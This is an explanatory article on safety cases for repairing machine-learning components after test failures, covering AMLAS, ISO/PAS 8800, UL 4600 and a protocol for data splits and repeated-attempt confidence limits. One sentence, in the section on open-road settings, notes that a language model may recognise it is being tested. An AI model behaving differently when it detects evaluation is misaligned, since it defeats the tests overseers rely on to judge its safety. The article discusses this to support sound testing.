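Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Developers train networks on one set of data and compare candidates on a separate second set. A third set, called verification data, is kept independent of development and is used only after the development team has judged the network fit for release. Verification data deliberately contains more difficult cases than normal use would, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. This makes it good for finding failures, but the failure rate on it should not be taken as the failure rate in use.

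AMLAS allows developers to repair a network after verification reveals a failure. They analyse the conditions that caused the failure, and may change the requirements or collect more data before improving the network. Once they improve the network this way, the old verification data has influenced it and is no longer fully independent of it.

The deployment stage of AMLAS applies again whenever engineers update a component. They check their assumptions about the hardware and software, then test the network on the device that will run it. In one example, the device stores weights less precisely than the development computer did, so the engineers have to repeat the verification on the device. Rounding the weights might undo part of a repair that consists of a few small weight changes.

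For cars, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). The final draft has a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and another on regularly re-evaluating the assurance argument while the system is in use. By February 2026, ISO had marked the document for revision. In Hawkins's example, engineers report the network's remaining known weaknesses, and the conditions that trigger them, to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then add protection elsewhere.

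UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of the standard UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It also requires a safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the case must show that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A repair changes the product that the case describes, so test results from the old network count as evidence only if the company can explain why they still hold for the new one.

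### Where test-then-fix works best

A factory camera that photographs one product under fixed lamps is close to ideal for testing a repair. Next month's photographs will look much like last month's, so a limit on the failure rate estimated from a random sample of recent ones should continue to hold. The company also knows which mistakes are costly. If the network accepts cracked parts, the developer can repair it using some photographs of cracked parts, test it on others, and get a fair idea of how well the repair worked.

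The argument is also reasonable when a dangerous failure needs attention before the company can retrain the network. The company would otherwise have to leave the failure in place or switch the system off. A patch that makes the failure rarer may be worth using for a few weeks, even if nobody knows exactly why it works, as long as it causes no more serious failure. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair* concludes that developers cannot easily prevent new errors on unknown data, but that customers may still need assurance that at least the known problems are gone.

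On an open road, undiscovered failures may matter more than known ones. Each round of repair removes failures that the generator can find, until it finds none. This could mean that the network has become safe, or only that it has learned to handle the generator's images. Attackers also look for failures the tests missed, and a language model may recognise that it is being tested. In these settings, passing the tests is evidence that certain known failures have become rarer, but it gives little reason to extend the system to new roads or reduce human supervision.

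### A protocol

Before the repair, the developer writes down which failure the repair targets, what harm that failure could cause, and the highest acceptable failure and break rates. They then divide the data, keeping all images from the same photograph or recording in the same set. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* used separate data for training, repair, selection and final testing. A safety claim needs three kinds of final test.

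| Set | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Repair set | Known failures and some correct inputs | Making the repair |
| Selection set | Other inputs of the same kinds | Choosing between candidates |
| Same-kind set | Unseen failures of the targeted kind | Repair rate |
| Other-method set | Failures from a different generator or from the field | Repair rate |
| Use set | A random sample of recent inputs from actual use | Failure rate and break rate |

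The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer makes the candidates, along with a comparison network that trains for equally long without the failures, and chooses one candidate using the selection set.
2. Someone outside the repair team runs the chosen network and the comparison network on the last three sets. If the repair misses any of the agreed targets, the team learns only that it failed.
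3. The tester runs the second generator again on the repaired network, because replaying old failures can make a repair look better than it is.
4. If the repair passes, the company reports the repair rate on each set, the break rate and the negative flip rate, with the numbers of inputs and the confidence limits. It lists the broken inputs by class and severity, and states how many candidates and test rounds came before.

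Once the team has seen which inputs in a final test set failed, it must stop using that set for final testing. It can add those inputs to the repair set or the collection of old tests. The use set also becomes outdated when conditions change, for example when the company fits a new camera or starts selling in another country.

A test set can be reused for more repair attempts if developers have learned only whether each attempt passed or failed. Suppose the company requires a failure rate below 0.5%, the use set has 1,000 inputs, and a pass means no failures. After a pass, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is ln(number of attempts/0.05) ÷ 1,000. This is 0.49% for the seventh attempt and 0.51% for the eighth, so the set can be used for seven attempts.

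Every attempt gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck, so the limit must account for repeated attempts even if each one uses a new test set. Ten attempts on ten fresh sets of 1,000 inputs give a limit of 0.53%. Ten pass-or-fail attempts on a single set of 10,000 give 0.053%, although a network is less likely to pass the larger set. Fresh sets have the advantage of letting the team examine the failures in each old set and use them for the next repair.
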